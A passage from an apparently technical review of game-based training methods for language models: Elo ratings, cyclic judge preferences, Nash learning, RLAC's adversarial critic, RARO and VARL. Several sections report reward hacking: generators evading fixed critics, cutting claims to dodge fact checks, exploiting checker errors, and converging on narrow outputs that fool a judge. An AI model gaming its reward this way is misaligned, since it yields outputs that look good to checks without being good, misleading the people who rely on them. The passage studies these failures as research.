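| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. No ranking of the three can predict all these results.

Ratings in a cycle also depend on the schedule. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs play equally often, their ratings end up equal, and the system predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every match. If A and C never meet, A's rating settles 191 points above B's, and B's settles 191 above C's. The system then gives A a 90% chance of beating C, though the true chance is 25%. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2025), in *The impact of intransitivity on the Elo rating system*, proved that ratings generally depend on who plays whom once preferences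 can form cycles. This matters for Elo-Evolve because ratings determine the matches, which determine later ratings.

Cycles can also stop a system from making progress. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) studied programs that repeatedly revise a text or prompt and keep each revision that passes a test. If the test is whether a judge prefers the new version to the current one, the program can replace A with C, C with B and B with A forever, even if the judge makes no errors. Hamm and Zhang proved that this cannot happen if each accepted revision truly raises a single numerical score. To ensure a true increase with high probability, they require the measured gain to exceed the measurement error by a set margin. This works when a program can verify the outputs, but an essay's score would have to come from a judge.

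### How often judges' preferences form cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's verdicts on three models form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It used AlpacaEval instructions and four trios of models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts formed cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions, little better than the 25% expected from coin tosses. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4% when the three models differed clearly in strength and 8.5% when they were closely matched.

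Newer judges do not always do better. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of judgments about long answers, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), Gupta and Kumar asked four judges to compare eight summaries of each document, or 56 possible trios per document. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios formed cycles, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. Methods for repairing the cycles did not bring the rankings closer to human ones, so Gupta and Kumar interpret the cycles as scattered noise.

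Many cycles seem to come from position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of similar length in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Among trios in which all three verdicts were the same in both orders, at most 1.7% formed cycles. In the worst cases, though, fewer than 170 of 800 trios met this condition.

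A judge may also switch between several consistent sets of priorities. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that combining verdicts from different orderings can produce cycles, even if each ordering has none. The travel plans above are an example, with one ordering for each criterion.

Only cycles between whole models matter for Elo-Evolve, and these seem to be rare. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and found no cycle in their overall win rates when the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo won half its comparisons with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If each model had a single rating, GPT-4-Turbo would also be expected to beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

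A rating is probably good enough for choosing a practice opponent of roughly the right strength, but it is less reliable as a measure of progress. Training changes the policy to win more comparisons, so the policy may find unusual answers that beat particular opponents, and a survey of existing models would not reveal this.

### Seeking a policy that no other beats

One alternative drops the single score and looks for a policy that wins at least half its matches against every possible opponent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed this as a way to train language models. They first train a preference model, which reads two answers and predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first. They then look for the policy

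π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The formula selects the policy π with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent π′. The two players' payoffs are P and 1 − P, so this is a constant-sum game. Any player can secure a 50% win rate by copying its opponent, so the solution never does worse than that. If both players use the solution, they are in a Nash equilibrium. Both this term and the method's name refer to the mathematician John Nash.

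In the travel-plan cycle, the equilibrium policy produces each kind of plan a third of the time. Elo-Evolve instead trains a policy to maximize wins against three particular models. If most of those models wrote plans like B's, the policy would learn to always write plans like A's, and would then lose to C.

Munos and colleagues also show how cycles arise when people disagree. In their example, 32% of people prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 34% prefer 1 to 3, and the other 34% prefer 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. A reward model trained on everyone's choices gives answer 1 a slightly higher score than the others, so a policy that maximizes the score always gives answer 1, even though people choose answer 2 over it 66% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives answers 1 and 2 with probability 34% each, and answer 3 with probability 32%. A small change in the population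 could make the score-maximizing policy switch completely to another answer, but would barely change the equilibrium policy.

Finding the equilibrium exactly is impractical for a language model, so the researchers approximate it through their choice of training opponent. In their main method, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. They tested different blends on summarizing online posts, with a larger model as the evaluator. The best policy won 59% of comparisons with a policy trained by pure self-play, 84% with one trained only against the starting model, and 60% with one trained on a conventional reward model. The researchers caution that the last comparison is not a fair test, because the two approaches used different learned models of human preferences.

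Three of the trained policies formed a cycle. The conventional policy beat the self-play policy, which beat one of the blends, which beat the conventional policy. But the winner's share never exceeded 51.1%, so the cycle could easily be noise.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) targets the same equilibrium, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion models. Zhao and colleagues' version of *Direct Nash Optimization* reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 32.5%, slightly below the starting model. This result is weak evidence against seeking an equilibrium, because they used their own code and a single fixed opponent.

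The equilibrium handles inconsistent preferences but does not correct biased ones. If longer answers always win, the equilibrium policy is the one that writes the longest answers.

### Ranking scientific hypotheses without training

Elo ratings can also select good outputs without changing the model. Google's Co-Scientist uses them to rank research hypotheses (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). A scientist describes a goal, and copies of the Gemini model with different instructions propose, criticize and compare ideas.

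Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. The model compares hypotheses in pairs, giving priority to similar hypotheses, new ones and those with high ratings. For the leading hypotheses, it writes out a debate between scientists before choosing a winner, and it compares the others more quickly. It then combines or refines the best hypotheses, and the new versions also compete. The system also summarizes common faults and adds the summary to later instructions.

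To test whether ratings track correctness, the researchers used GPQA diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They treated each question as a research goal and grouped the system's answers by rating. Answers with higher ratings were correct more often, and choosing the top-rated answer to each question gave 78.4% accuracy. The pattern held in later experiments, when the researchers ranked answers to each question separately, so it can't be explained by answers to easy questions getting higher ratings.

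In further tests, when both ideas had high ratings, the model identified the correct one more reliably after writing a debate than after a simple comparison. Debates also nearly eliminated its bias towards the idea it read second. Refining the ideas seemed to help as well, raising accuracy from 70.9% to 75.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −2 to 11 points.

These tests show that the ratings are related to correctness when a question has a known answer. It is harder to tell whether higher-rated hypotheses are better. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, but the ratings came from the same system that produced the hypotheses. Experts also ranked Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three other models on 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is close to the 2.5 expected if the experts had no preference.

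Laboratory experiments provide a check that the system can't influence. For acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, experts chose five existing drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of them inhibited cancer cells. The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this cancer. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited several types of leukemia cell. It worked on one type at about an eighteenth of the dose needed to affect the noncancerous cells used for comparison. Some of the system's suggestions are useful, but the researchers did not test a comparable set of low-ranked drugs, so the experiments don't show how much the Elo ratings contributed.

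## A critic that must name a checkable flaw (RLAC)

In ArenaRL and Elo-Evolve, a judge picks the better output without having to show what is wrong with the other one. In RLAC (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic), a critic instead names one specific flaw in the generator's output. An outside check, such as a Wikipedia lookup or a test run, then determines whether the flaw is there. The generator wins if it isn't.

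In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the method on short biographies and computer programs. They released the paper in November 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They wanted to avoid checking each output exhaustively, because an eight-sentence biography contains about 30 factual claims, which are laborious to check one by one, and a program may have to handle an unlimited number of inputs.

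### The worst requirement decides

Every prompt comes with a set of requirements. For example, every claim in a biography must be true, and a program must return the right result for every possible input. Wu and colleagues count an output as correct only if it meets every requirement, so a biography with 29 true claims and one false one is incorrect.

This means that only the worst requirement matters. If a critic can go straight to a requirement that the output fails, a single check is enough to show that the output is incorrect. The training goal is therefore

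max over π of the min over π_c of E[R(s, a, c)]

Here s is the prompt, π is the generator, and a is its output. The critic, π_c, reads the prompt and output and names a requirement, c. R is 1 if the output meets that requirement and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over prompts, outputs and named requirements. The critic is trained to minimize this average and the generator to maximize it. Against a perfect critic, the average equals the share of outputs with no flaws, so the best generator is the one that most often writes fully correct outputs.

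### One round on a biography

Wu and colleagues give an example about Amina Wadud, a scholar of Islam. A round works as follows:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of Wadud. Sentence 6 of one of them describes Wadud as the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque.
2. The critic reads the biography and gives a reason, a sentence number and a claim of up to eight words. In the example, a trained critic picks sentence 6, because the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.
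3. A program checks that the claim really appears in that sentence. Without this step, the critic could win by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the generator.
4. FactScore, an automatic fact-checking system, looks for evidence in Wikipedia and returns true or false.
5. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

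The payoffs always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game. Before training, the critic made a much weaker objection to the same biography, denying that Wadud was a prominent scholar based in the United States.

Each check covers only one claim. The example biography also describes Wadud as a professor at the University of Durham, and neither version of the critic questioned this. In the experiments, the critic named four claims per biography, and a biography had to pass all four checks to count as a success.

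### Learning from preferred and rejected samples

RLAC trains both players with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of samples instead of computing advantages. For the generator, a pair consists of two biographies of the same person, one that survived (a⁺) and one that failed (a⁻). DPO adjusts the generator to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a⁺) / π_ref(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻) / π_ref(a⁻))])

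π(a⁺) is the probability that the generator gives to the preferred biography, and π_ref(a⁺) is the probability that a reference copy gives to it. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable a biography has become since the program made the copy, which it does after every round. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds to changes. The loss falls as the preferred biography gains probability relative to the rejected one. Once the difference is large, the pair has little further effect.

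The critic learns the same way, from pairs of claims about one biography. In each pair, the preferred claim is one the check found false, and the rejected claim is either true or missing from the biography.

If all ten biographies succeed or all ten fail, there are no pairs and the generator learns nothing from that person. A perfect critic would therefore produce few pairs at first, because the larger of the two models tested made about 12 false claims per biography before training, and almost every attempt would fail. A weaker critic passes some biographies, and it tends to pass the more accurate ones. If it picks four claims at random to check, a biography in which a tenth of the claims are false passes about 66% of the time, and one in which a third are false passes about 20% of the time. The generator can then learn to make fewer mistakes long before it can write a flawless biography.

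### Four claims instead of thirty

For the biography experiment, Wu and colleagues used 120 biography subjects for training and 50 for testing. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and with training on scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B. FactScore is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Training | True claims | False claims | FactScore | Checks during training |
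|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Every claim checked (FactTune-FS) | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used less than a fifth as many checks as FactTune-FS. Each round checks four claims in each of ten biographies for 120 people, or 4,800 claims, so RLAC's total of 76,800 checks corresponds to 16 rounds. Checking all of the roughly 30 claims in each biography would take about 36,000 checks per round. The reduction is smaller for shorter, four-sentence biographies, where RLAC used 38,400 checks and FactTune-FS used 168,735. These counts don't include the compute needed to run and train the critic, which is as large a model as the generator.

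The gain in accuracy is less certain, because a difference of 0.022 is small for a test on 50 people. But the smaller Qwen3-4B, which the researchers trained three times with each method, averaged 0.831 with RLAC and 0.793 with FactTune-FS. RLAC also scored slightly higher on descriptions of medical conditions, at 0.955 against 0.945, with about a seventh of the checks.

One possible reason fewer checks could produce better results is that FactTune-FS counts overlapping claims separately. Wu and colleagues show that one sentence about Aaron Kwok, a Hong Kong singer and actor, can yield seven claims, six of which are variations on his profession, so a mistake about his profession would count several times.

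RLAC used FactScore both as the check during training and to measure the final results. If the generator learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes, the results would not show it. FactTune-FS has the same problem, so this casts more doubt on the size of the improvement than on the comparison between the two methods.

### Checking programs against other programs

In the code experiment, the critic names an input meant to make the generator's program fail. The check runs the program and a reference solution on that input. The generator wins if the outputs match, and the critic wins if they differ or the program crashes. An input that the reference solution can't handle isn't a valid test.

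In one example, the generator had to write a function that resizes a drawing canvas and fills any new area with empty pixels. Its program erased the drawing and returned an empty canvas. The untrained critic tested it on an already empty canvas, which could not reveal the bug. The trained critic tested it on a filled two-by-two canvas enlarged to three by three.

The dataset had no reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues generated them with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and kept those that passed the dataset's tests. They trained on 2,000 problems, about 9% of the 22,000 used by two earlier methods, AceCoder-Rule and AceCoder-RM. AceCoder-Rule runs the dataset's tests, and AceCoder-RM uses a learned reward model. The scores below are averages over nine benchmark results.

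| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| AceCoder-RM | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| AceCoder-Rule | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC scored 2.4 and 1.5 points higher than the starting models and beat AceCoder-Rule by less than a point each time. It ran 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for AceCoder-Rule. It also used fewer training problems, which is the more useful reduction because tests of this kind take little compute.

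The check is less independent here than in the biography experiment. In the second column, the same model wrote the reference solutions and served as the starting generator. If the model misreads a problem the same way in both roles, the outputs match and the check misses the mistake. The dataset's tests catch only some of these cases, because GPT-4o wrote them and they contain errors. The researchers repeated the experiment with reference solutions from GPT-4o, and the average was almost the same, at 56.5, so shared mistakes probably don't explain the gain.

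### When the critic stops learning

Wu and colleagues also trained generators against a fixed critic, which stayed as it was at the start. In a further test, they replaced the check's verdicts with random ones. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B:

| Training | True claims | False claims | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
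| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

Training with the fixed critic produced a slightly higher FactScore, partly because the generator made fewer claims. Its biographies contained fewer true claims than before training, whereas the generator paired with the trained critic made more true claims and fewer false ones.

The generator also learned to evade the fixed critic. By the end, about 81% of the fixed critic's accusations failed. Roughly 82% of the claims in the test biographies were true, so picking a claim at random would have worked about as well. Only about 60% of the trained critic's accusations failed after 16 rounds.

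On code, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The fixed critic had begun to write minor variations of its earlier tests, and the generator could avoid them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs. The share could also fall because better programs have fewer bugs to find. But the generator improved less with the fixed critic, reaching 92.1% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 93.3% with the trained critic. That is a difference of only two of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the biographies are stronger evidence for training the critic.

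*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues) makes the same case for critics that give written feedback to agents. As an agent learns, it makes different kinds of errors, and feedback from a fixed critic becomes less useful.

### Blind spots

The mathematical argument for RLAC assumes a critic that always finds a flaw if there is one. Such a critic would have won nearly every time, because the biographies still contained almost five false claims on average, but the trained critic won only about 40% of the time.

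A critic that misses every kind of flaw at the same rate only weakens the training signal. Missing some kinds more often than others is worse, because the generator can raise its reward by switching to errors the critic tends to miss. Suppose the critic catches wrong dates 80% of the time and invented awards 10% of the time. A biography with a wrong date then earns an average reward of 0.2, and one with an invented award earns 0.9.

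Training the critic helps only if it sometimes identifies a real error. If it never questions a claim about an award, for example, it never gets a training pair showing that such claims are worth questioning. The critic and generator also start as copies of the same model, and the critic has to rely on what it already knows, so it may not challenge a false belief they share. It can still learn that certain kinds of claims are often wrong.

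A critic that keeps adapting may also stop looking for a kind of bug once the generator has fixed it, because the search no longer earns a reward. The bug can then return. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a similar game, where one model writes programs and another writes tests to break them. The system keeps a record of the tests that programs have failed and reruns them later. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, was 72.7% with this record and 69.7% without it. When the test writer couldn't see the program, the score was 68.7%, which supports RLAC's idea of searching for the flaws of a particular output.

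Code-A1 also shows why the rules must reward valid accusations. The test writer has to predict the correct output for each test, and half its reward depends on how many of its tests are valid. When the researchers rewarded only difficulty, training became unstable and the test writer's score on a separate benchmark fell from 7.14 to 3.94. When they rewarded only validity, it wrote trivial tests.

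### Errors in the check

The argument also depends on the check being right. Training with random verdicts left the generator slightly worse than before, but a real check's mistakes are more systematic, and a critic can learn to find them. If FactScore wrongly rejected one true claim in 20, perhaps because Wikipedia does not mention it, a method that checks every claim would take about 5% off the score of a flawless biography. But a flawless biography with 27 claims has a 75% chance of containing at least one claim the check would reject, so a critic that learned to spot such claims could beat three-quarters of flawless biographies of that length.

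The generator would then learn to leave out true but obscure facts. Searching for the worst claim is useful when the check is reliable, but it magnifies the errors of an unreliable check.

### Matters of taste

Many complaints about an essay, such as that it is dull or that a joke falls flat, cannot be checked independently. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of RLAC under similar conditions. The tasks involved interpreting people's behavior, and a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, decided whether the critic's accusations were correct. The researchers used human labels only to measure the results. They also had the frozen model judge the answers directly, without a critic.

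| Task | Starting model | Frozen model as judge | RLAC with the frozen model as check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining why people in videos act as they do | 55.25 | 57.33 | 56.75 |
| Telling whether a speaker's sentiment is positive | 64.86 | 67.35 | 67.15 |
| Detecting humor | 63.11 | 60.44 | 61.96 |
| Respecting preferences a user has stated | 44.72 | 46.73 | 55.27 |

RLAC made humor detection slightly worse and did about as well as direct judging on the first two tasks. Its only large gain was on user preferences, where the earlier conversation often contains explicit evidence. A model can check whether an answer ignores a stated preference by reading the text, but it is harder to check this way whether a remark is funny, and the verdict becomes another opinion. The preference task also had the lowest starting score, so it had more room to improve.

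Ong and colleagues developed a rival method, so they had no special reason to get the best results from RLAC, although they describe several steps they took to keep the comparison fair. Their own method scored 69.46 on humor with the same frozen model. It compares two answers at a time and combines many small tests, such as whether a speaker's tone contradicts their words. RLAC's reliance on a single alleged flaw may therefore be part of the problem.

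The worst-requirement rule works poorly for matters of taste. One false claim is a good reason to reject a biography, but almost any essay contains something that some reader dislikes. If one complaint is enough to fail an essay, the safest essay is one that offends nobody. A critic could instead argue its case to a judge, as in debate, but the judge would have to decide which arguments to believe.

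### Saying less leaves less to attack

In the biography game, the critic can only dispute claims the generator has made, so it can't object that something important is missing. Each additional claim gives the generator another chance to lose, so a biography that said almost nothing would be almost impossible to beat.

The generator has a strong incentive to make fewer claims. If each claim independently has an 88.9% chance of being true, a biography with 27 claims is flawless about 4% of the time, and one with ten is flawless about 31% of the time, even though its individual claims are no more accurate.

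Wu and colleagues prefer the trained critic to the fixed one because its generator produced more true claims, 21.58 compared with 17.77. But their formal goal is a biography with no false claims, and the fixed critic's generator came closer to that, with 3.77 false claims compared with 4.84. It is reasonable to prefer more information, but that preference is not part of the reward.

Other researchers have seen models take this shortcut. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), reports that rewarding only the share of true claims taught a model to write shorter, less detailed answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same failure and reports a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy.

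Chen and colleagues added a reward for detail, which grows with the logarithm of the number of true claims. But a model could increase this reward by adding facts that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes, an immigration lawyer, gave one sentence about Wildes and then a long account of immigration law. The researchers therefore added a third reward for answers that a judge model preferred to the starting model's. With all three rewards, the share of true claims rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks, and answers contained 23% more true claims.

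RLAC doesn't reward detail. The number of sentences is fixed, but a sentence can contain many claims or few, so a model can avoid errors by making fewer claims. With Qwen3-8B, the total number of claims fell from about 34 to 27, although the number of true claims rose by almost two. Programs offer less room for this shortcut because the problem determines what a program must do, and the critic can test for a missing feature.

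## Telling the model's answer from an expert's (RARO)

RLAC needs an outside check for every alleged flaw, so it is little help with complaints that are hard to check, such as that a poem is dull. Good poems are easy to collect, though, and RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization) turns a collection of good answers into a game. A critic sees a question and two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy, and earns a reward for picking the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks its answer instead. Nobody has to score the answers, because the trainer knows which one came from the expert.

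In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tested the method on number puzzles, mathematics and poetry. A single language model acts as both policy and critic, with different instructions for each role. It reasons in writing before giving an answer or a verdict, but the critic sees only the policy's final answer.

### The payoffs

The critic can also call a tie. These are the payoffs for the puzzles and mathematics:

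| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 | 1.15 |

The critic gets more reward on average by calling a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. The game is not constant-sum, because the players' combined reward is higher for a tie than for a choice. If the critic can only guess, both players get more reward on average from a tie.

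If the policy's answers become statistically identical to the expert's, the critic can identify the expert's answer only half the time, so its best strategy is to call a tie every time. The policy then gets a reward of 0.6 whatever it writes, so this is an equilibrium. If the policy's answers later got worse, the critic could get a higher reward by picking one of the answers again, which would push the policy back towards the expert.

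Allowing ties also reduces the role of luck. If the critic had to guess between equally good answers, some of the policy's attempts would get a reward of 1 and others 0, and training would make the lucky ones more likely. When every attempt ties, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

### Earlier imitation games

RARO descends from the generative adversarial networks that Goodfellow and colleagues used to produce images. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied the idea to behavior in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a discriminator and a learner improve in turn. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's behavior from the learner's, and the learner then changes its policy to fool the discriminator. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) traces GAIL to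 a weakness of simple copying, which works poorly when the learner drifts into situations unlike the expert's examples.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from 2024, applied a similar game to language models without a separate discriminator. It uses the same kind of loss as RLAC, with the expert's answer as the preferred sample and an answer from the model's previous version as the rejected one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that SPIN is also a form of adversarial imitation, in which the model's own probabilities supply the reward.

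RARO extends the approach to models that reason before answering. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the expert's answer directly. For a reasoning model, that probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to the answer, which is impractical to compute. Cai and colleagues instead look for a reward r that would lead a policy to give the expert's answers. They adjust r in the direction

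(1/β) × (E_expert[∇r] − E_policy[∇r])

Here ∇r is the change that most increases an answer's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The first average is over the expert's answers and the second over the policy's. Each adjustment therefore raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's, and the two terms cancel once the answers match. The derivation assumes a critic that sees one answer at a time, so the side-by-side comparison and the tie are practical additions.

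### Puzzles, mathematics and poems

In the Countdown puzzles, the policy has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems, and their known answers served as the expert answers. For poetry, the researchers used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each one.

No program can check a poem, so GPT-5 scored each one and compared it with the original. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and a 7-billion-parameter version on the other tasks.

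| Training | Countdown accuracy | DeepMath accuracy | Poetry score (0–100) | Wins against the expert's poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| The same, with explanations added by the starting model | 12.5% | 48.6% | 57.7 | 5.1% |
| Repeated DPO, similar to SPIN | 40.4% | 36.9% | 66.5 | 5.1% |
| Reward for reasoning that makes the expert's answer probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
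| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| RLVR | 57.7% | 66.2% | – | – |

On Countdown, RARO came within 3.3 points of RLVR. Checking a Countdown solution takes only a little arithmetic, so a critic that learns to do it is nearly as useful as a program. The gap was 8.7 points on DeepMath, where the critic may have to solve the problem itself to check an answer. At each of the three model sizes tested, RARO achieved about 55% to 60% of RLVR's improvement over the starting model.

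The poetry result is harder to interpret. RARO's poems beat the expert poems about four times as often as any other method's did, but a policy as good as the poets would win half the time. GPT-5 was also the only judge. Training was less stable on this task, and performance fluctuated as it improved.

The trained critic can also choose among several attempts by judging a knockout between them. With 16 attempts, this raised DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%, but the 7B model's poems still won only 25.0% of comparisons with the experts' poems. The critic may have learned to distinguish the experts' poems from the model's without learning which of the model's poems were best.

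Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, found a similar difference with a much simpler discriminator, which uses eight features of a response, including its length, topics and helpfulness. It scored a random example response higher than a random model response 83% of the time for adult audiences and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 responses from one model, a judge preferred its choice to a random alternative only 54% of the time for adults and 63% for children, excluding ties. The 16 responses were often very similar, which may explain part of the drop.

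### What happens when parts are missing

Cai and colleagues removed one part of RARO at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives no reasoning | 35.9% |
| Critic has no memory of past answers | 35.4% |

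Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.9 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning reached 35.7%, so removing the critic's reasoning or memory eliminated roughly all of the game's advantage over it.

Without reasoning, the critic called every comparison a tie, because a critic that can't pick the expert's answer at least 55% of the time gets more reward by always calling a tie. Every attempt by the policy then gets a reward of 0.6, good or bad, so the policy stops learning.

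A critic can work without reasoning under different rules. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a separate judge to estimate the probability that a single answer is a reference answer. The judge learns directly from the correct labels, has no tie option and writes no reasoning. Its estimate is the policy's reward. On multiplying four-digit numbers, a 0.6-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 94.9%, compared with 93.8% for RLVR.

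Two things helped the method. It trained for longer than the RLVR baseline, and the judge's instructions described the reference answers as exact products, so the method didn't have to learn the goal from examples.

When RARO's critic was given only one answer at a time, the policy's reward became highly variable. With nothing to compare the answer against, the critic may label it the expert's on one run and the policy's on the next, so the reward jumps between 1 and 0. Bou and colleagues avoid this by using the probability that the judge assigns to the answer being a reference as the reward, so a 50% probability earns 0.5 every time.

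The lack of memory let old tricks return, much as fixed bugs can return in Code-A1. Suppose the critic mistakes poems with old-fashioned words for the expert's, and the policy learns to write them. Once the critic learns to recognize these poems, the policy switches to very short lines. The critic no longer sees old-fashioned poems and gradually forgets how to spot them, so the policy can go back to its first trick. In the run without memory, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labeled everything a tie.

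The remedy is a *replay buffer*, a store of past answers. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 attempts at each question, and the program pairs each attempt with the expert's answer.
2. The critic judges these pairs, and its verdicts determine the policy's rewards.
3. The program assembles a practice set for the critic. Half the pairs come from the current step and half from the buffer, which holds answers from all earlier steps.
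4. The critic judges the practice set and earns rewards for its own verdicts.
5. The program updates the shared model using both players' rewards, and the new pairs go into the buffer.

The old answers train only the critic, not the policy. They make it harder for the policy to reuse a trick, because the critic keeps training on it after the policy stops using it. But the trick's share of that training shrinks over time. After 1,000 steps, a trick that the policy used for only 20 of them would make up about 1% of the critic's training.

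A buffer doesn't stop the policy from learning new ways to fool the judge. Bou and colleagues used one while training a policy to write abstracts for grant proposals. The judge remained accurate on old abstracts, but its accuracy on new ones repeatedly fell and recovered. RARO's rewards also oscillated on poetry despite the buffer.

Still, a judge that adapts can be much better than a fixed one. In another experiment, Bou and colleagues asked the policy for research abstracts without naming a field, though all the reference abstracts were biomedical. A fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, knew the field and compared each generated abstract with a real one. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. The policy learned to write varied biomedical abstracts when the judge trained alongside it.

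### Adding human examples to a correctness check

Examples can also supplement an outside check. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two in a method called VARL, published in July 2026. The reward is

R = correct × D

The first term is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 otherwise. D is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is one of the demonstrations, which are usually written by people. A program that passes its tests gets a reward equal to D, while one that fails gets no reward, even if it looks human-written. If the policy's correct outputs became indistinguishable from the demonstrations, an ideal discriminator would assign each of them 0.5, so only correctness would affect the reward.

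The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the check, because its judgments of the others have no effect. It also uses replay buffers, drawing half its training examples from recent outputs and half at random from the whole run. Its training pauses whenever its accuracy reaches 80%, so that it doesn't become too strong relative to the policy.

The first test was fixing bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human corrections as examples. VARL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR. But the model trained with RLVR rewrote whole programs, despite an instruction not to, while the one trained with VARL made small edits like a human programmer's. Training on the discriminator's reward alone also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy.

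For stories, the "check" was a judge model's preference between the policy's story and a human one. According to a different, stronger judge, VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's preference alone did slightly better, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the other methods' stories. VARL's stories stayed more varied and closer to the human mix.

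The story discriminator read short descriptions of plot, characters and style. When it read the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length, which varied widely during training. However, Wiliński and colleagues warn that a policy can still over-optimize a reward based on a few chosen features.

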